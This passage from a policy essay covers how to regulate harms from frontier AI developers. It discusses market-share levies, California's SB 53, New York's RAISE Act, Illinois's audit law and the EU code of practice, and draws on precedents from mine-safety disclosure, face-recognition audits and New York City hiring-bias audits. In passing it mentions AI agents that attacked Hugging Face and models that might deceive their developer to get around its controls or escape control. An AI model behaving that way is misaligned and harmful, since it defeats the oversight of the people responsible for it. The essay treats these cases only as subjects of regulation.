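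Designing a levy that changes conduct is harder when several companies contribute to the harm. Suppose developers together cause $1 billion of harm a year, and a regulator that can measure only the total bills them for it in proportion to market share. A developer that has 30 percent of the market and causes 30 percent of the harm pays $300 million. If it halves its own harm, the total falls to $850 million and its bill falls to $255 million. It has prevented $150 million of harm but saved only $45 million, so it would not make the change if that cost $100 million.

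In 1988, the economist Kathleen Segerson studied the same problem in water pollution caused by runoff from many farms. She proposed charging each polluter for the whole change in total pollution, not just a share of it. The developer in the example would then make the change, because doing so would save it $150 million. But every company's bill would also rise when a rival behaved worse. Companies would call that unfair, with some justification.

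Florida has used a milder version of this idea south of Lake Okeechobee, where phosphorus from farms was damaging the Everglades. Under a 1994 law, farmers paid a per-acre tax that they could reduce if phosphorus leaving the whole area, adjusted for rainfall, fell by more than 25 percent. The area has met that target nearly every year since. Each farm also had to adopt approved practices, so the tax was not the only cause. The scheme depended on the state being able to measure phosphorus in the canals directly rather than estimate it from surveys.

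### What the new laws cover

Three American states now impose duties on developers of the most advanced models, through laws that share much of their wording. All three cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

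New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and requires most reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. California and Illinois also protect some whistleblowers.

None of the three laws covers a slow effect on society, such as a chatbot leaving millions of students slightly worse at mathematics. All three use the definition of catastrophe that limits SB 53's whistleblower protections, so the harm must come from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois kept this single-incident test. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision.

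The range of incidents that developers must report is nearly as narrow. Most involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

The public will learn little from these reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts them from freedom of information requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2028. The Act gives individuals no right to sue under it. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or "factor" may be responsible for a harm, so developers can use the problem of many hands as a defence. Large developers must fund the state office that oversees them,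 each paying a share the state sets, but this levy will not compensate anyone for harm.

The audits in Illinois are more demanding. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, but would have no reason to ask how its chatbot affects schoolwork.

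The EU's AI Act covers more, because it requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to society (the consultancy Emergo by UL quotes part of the term's definition). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

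Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, so a diffuse harm could qualify. However, the risk must arise from the model's advanced capabilities, and slow harms are less likely to qualify because the code lists speed among the features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. The developer also makes the first judgement about which additional risks to examine.

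Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before releasing a model, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A slow harm would never trigger either deadline, so the risk assessment is the part of the European system that could detect one.

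| | Start | Main duties | Slow effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Public framework, incident reports within 15 days | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Not covered |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Public framework, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audit | Not covered |
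| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Risk assessment before release, serious incident reports | Covered if the developer or the Commission treats them as systemic |

### Mines, faces and job applicants

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they change what developers do. Older rules and audits provide some evidence, including two cases that Allmendinger and colleagues cite as successes for public disclosure.

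In 2010, Congress required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in those reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared their mines with others whose owners did not have to file. Relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13 percent and citations for safety violations by 11 percent. The mine safety regulator had already published the records on its website, so the declines came from putting them in front of investors and the executives who sign the reports. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that owners did more than improve their paperwork.

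The mining rule worked on a harm that inspectors could count and clearly trace to one mine. Published audits of face recognition dealt with a harm that was harder to see, a pattern of errors that no one could have discovered from their own photograph alone. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

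Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year and added two companies that the first audit had left out:

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved greatly within months. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not cover, had the same public warning, but their error rates were still about as high as those it had found at the named companies. Nobody had measected their error rates earlier, so they may have improved somewhat, but the comparison suggests that audits mainly lead the companies they cover to improve. That is a reason to require audits of every large developer by law rather than rely on researchers who can afford to test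 only a few.

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, with poor results. Employers that use it must get a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without them were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own does.

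Xiao and colleagues point out that even an employer that publishes an audit does not have to correct any bias it reveals. They add that some employers can get around the law's purpose by publishing superficial results or adding a human reviewer to the process.

The city also relied on complaints to enforce the law, although the law itself required routine checks. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about the law never reached the department. When the department checked 32 companies itself, it found one possible violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

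### Objections to routine duties

Companies may satisfy a duty on paper without changing what they do. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyberattacks regardless of their actual exposure. The warnings then became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. AI warnings may be following the same pattern. The share of the largest American listed companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

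The frameworks that the state laws depend on are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible.

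Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct, so some companies may do more than they promise. They found that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would score 54 percent, so regulators could ask for much more without inventing new practices. Another remedy, based on the mining rule, is to make companies publish a count of injuries instead of a description of their procedures.

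Companies can also weaken a duty before it becomes law. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten to follow California's SB 53, which the state had changed at the urging of AI developers. A California Assembly committee said SB 53 took a "very light-touch approach".

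Capture can continue after a law passes, since an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had some of the audits checked afterwards. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, but will not let them tie payment to the result.

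Cost is a weaker objection to these laws than to most. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which already write frameworks and test their models. Broader duties would cost more, and people other than developers would bear some of the cost. For instance, schools would have to give the tests that provide a baseline, and a levy might raise the price of a chatbot.

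A rule written before anyone understands a harm may also restrict the wrong thing. A law requiring chatbots to refuse homework questions might prevent the loss in the Turkish mathematics experiment but also ban the version that gave hints and did little damage. This is a good argument against choosing a remedy early, but a much weaker one against measuring. A measurement that turns out to be useless is also easier to abandon than a ban. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" for harms that are not yet understood, arguing that reports of harm can show which regulators already have the power to act and where new powers are necessary.

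Critics could add that routine duties do not really replace scandals, because legislators often need one before they will act. Congress passed the mining rule, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, three months after an April 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. But owners have had to publish their records every year since, without another disaster to prompt them.

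The state AI laws also show that legislators can act before the disaster they fear. The sponsor of the Illinois law said it set safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. It probably helped that a biological attack is easy to imagine. A gradual decline in mathematics scores is harder to picture, but monitoring has to begin before the decline is large enough to alarm anyone, because a baseline measured afterwards would already include the loss.
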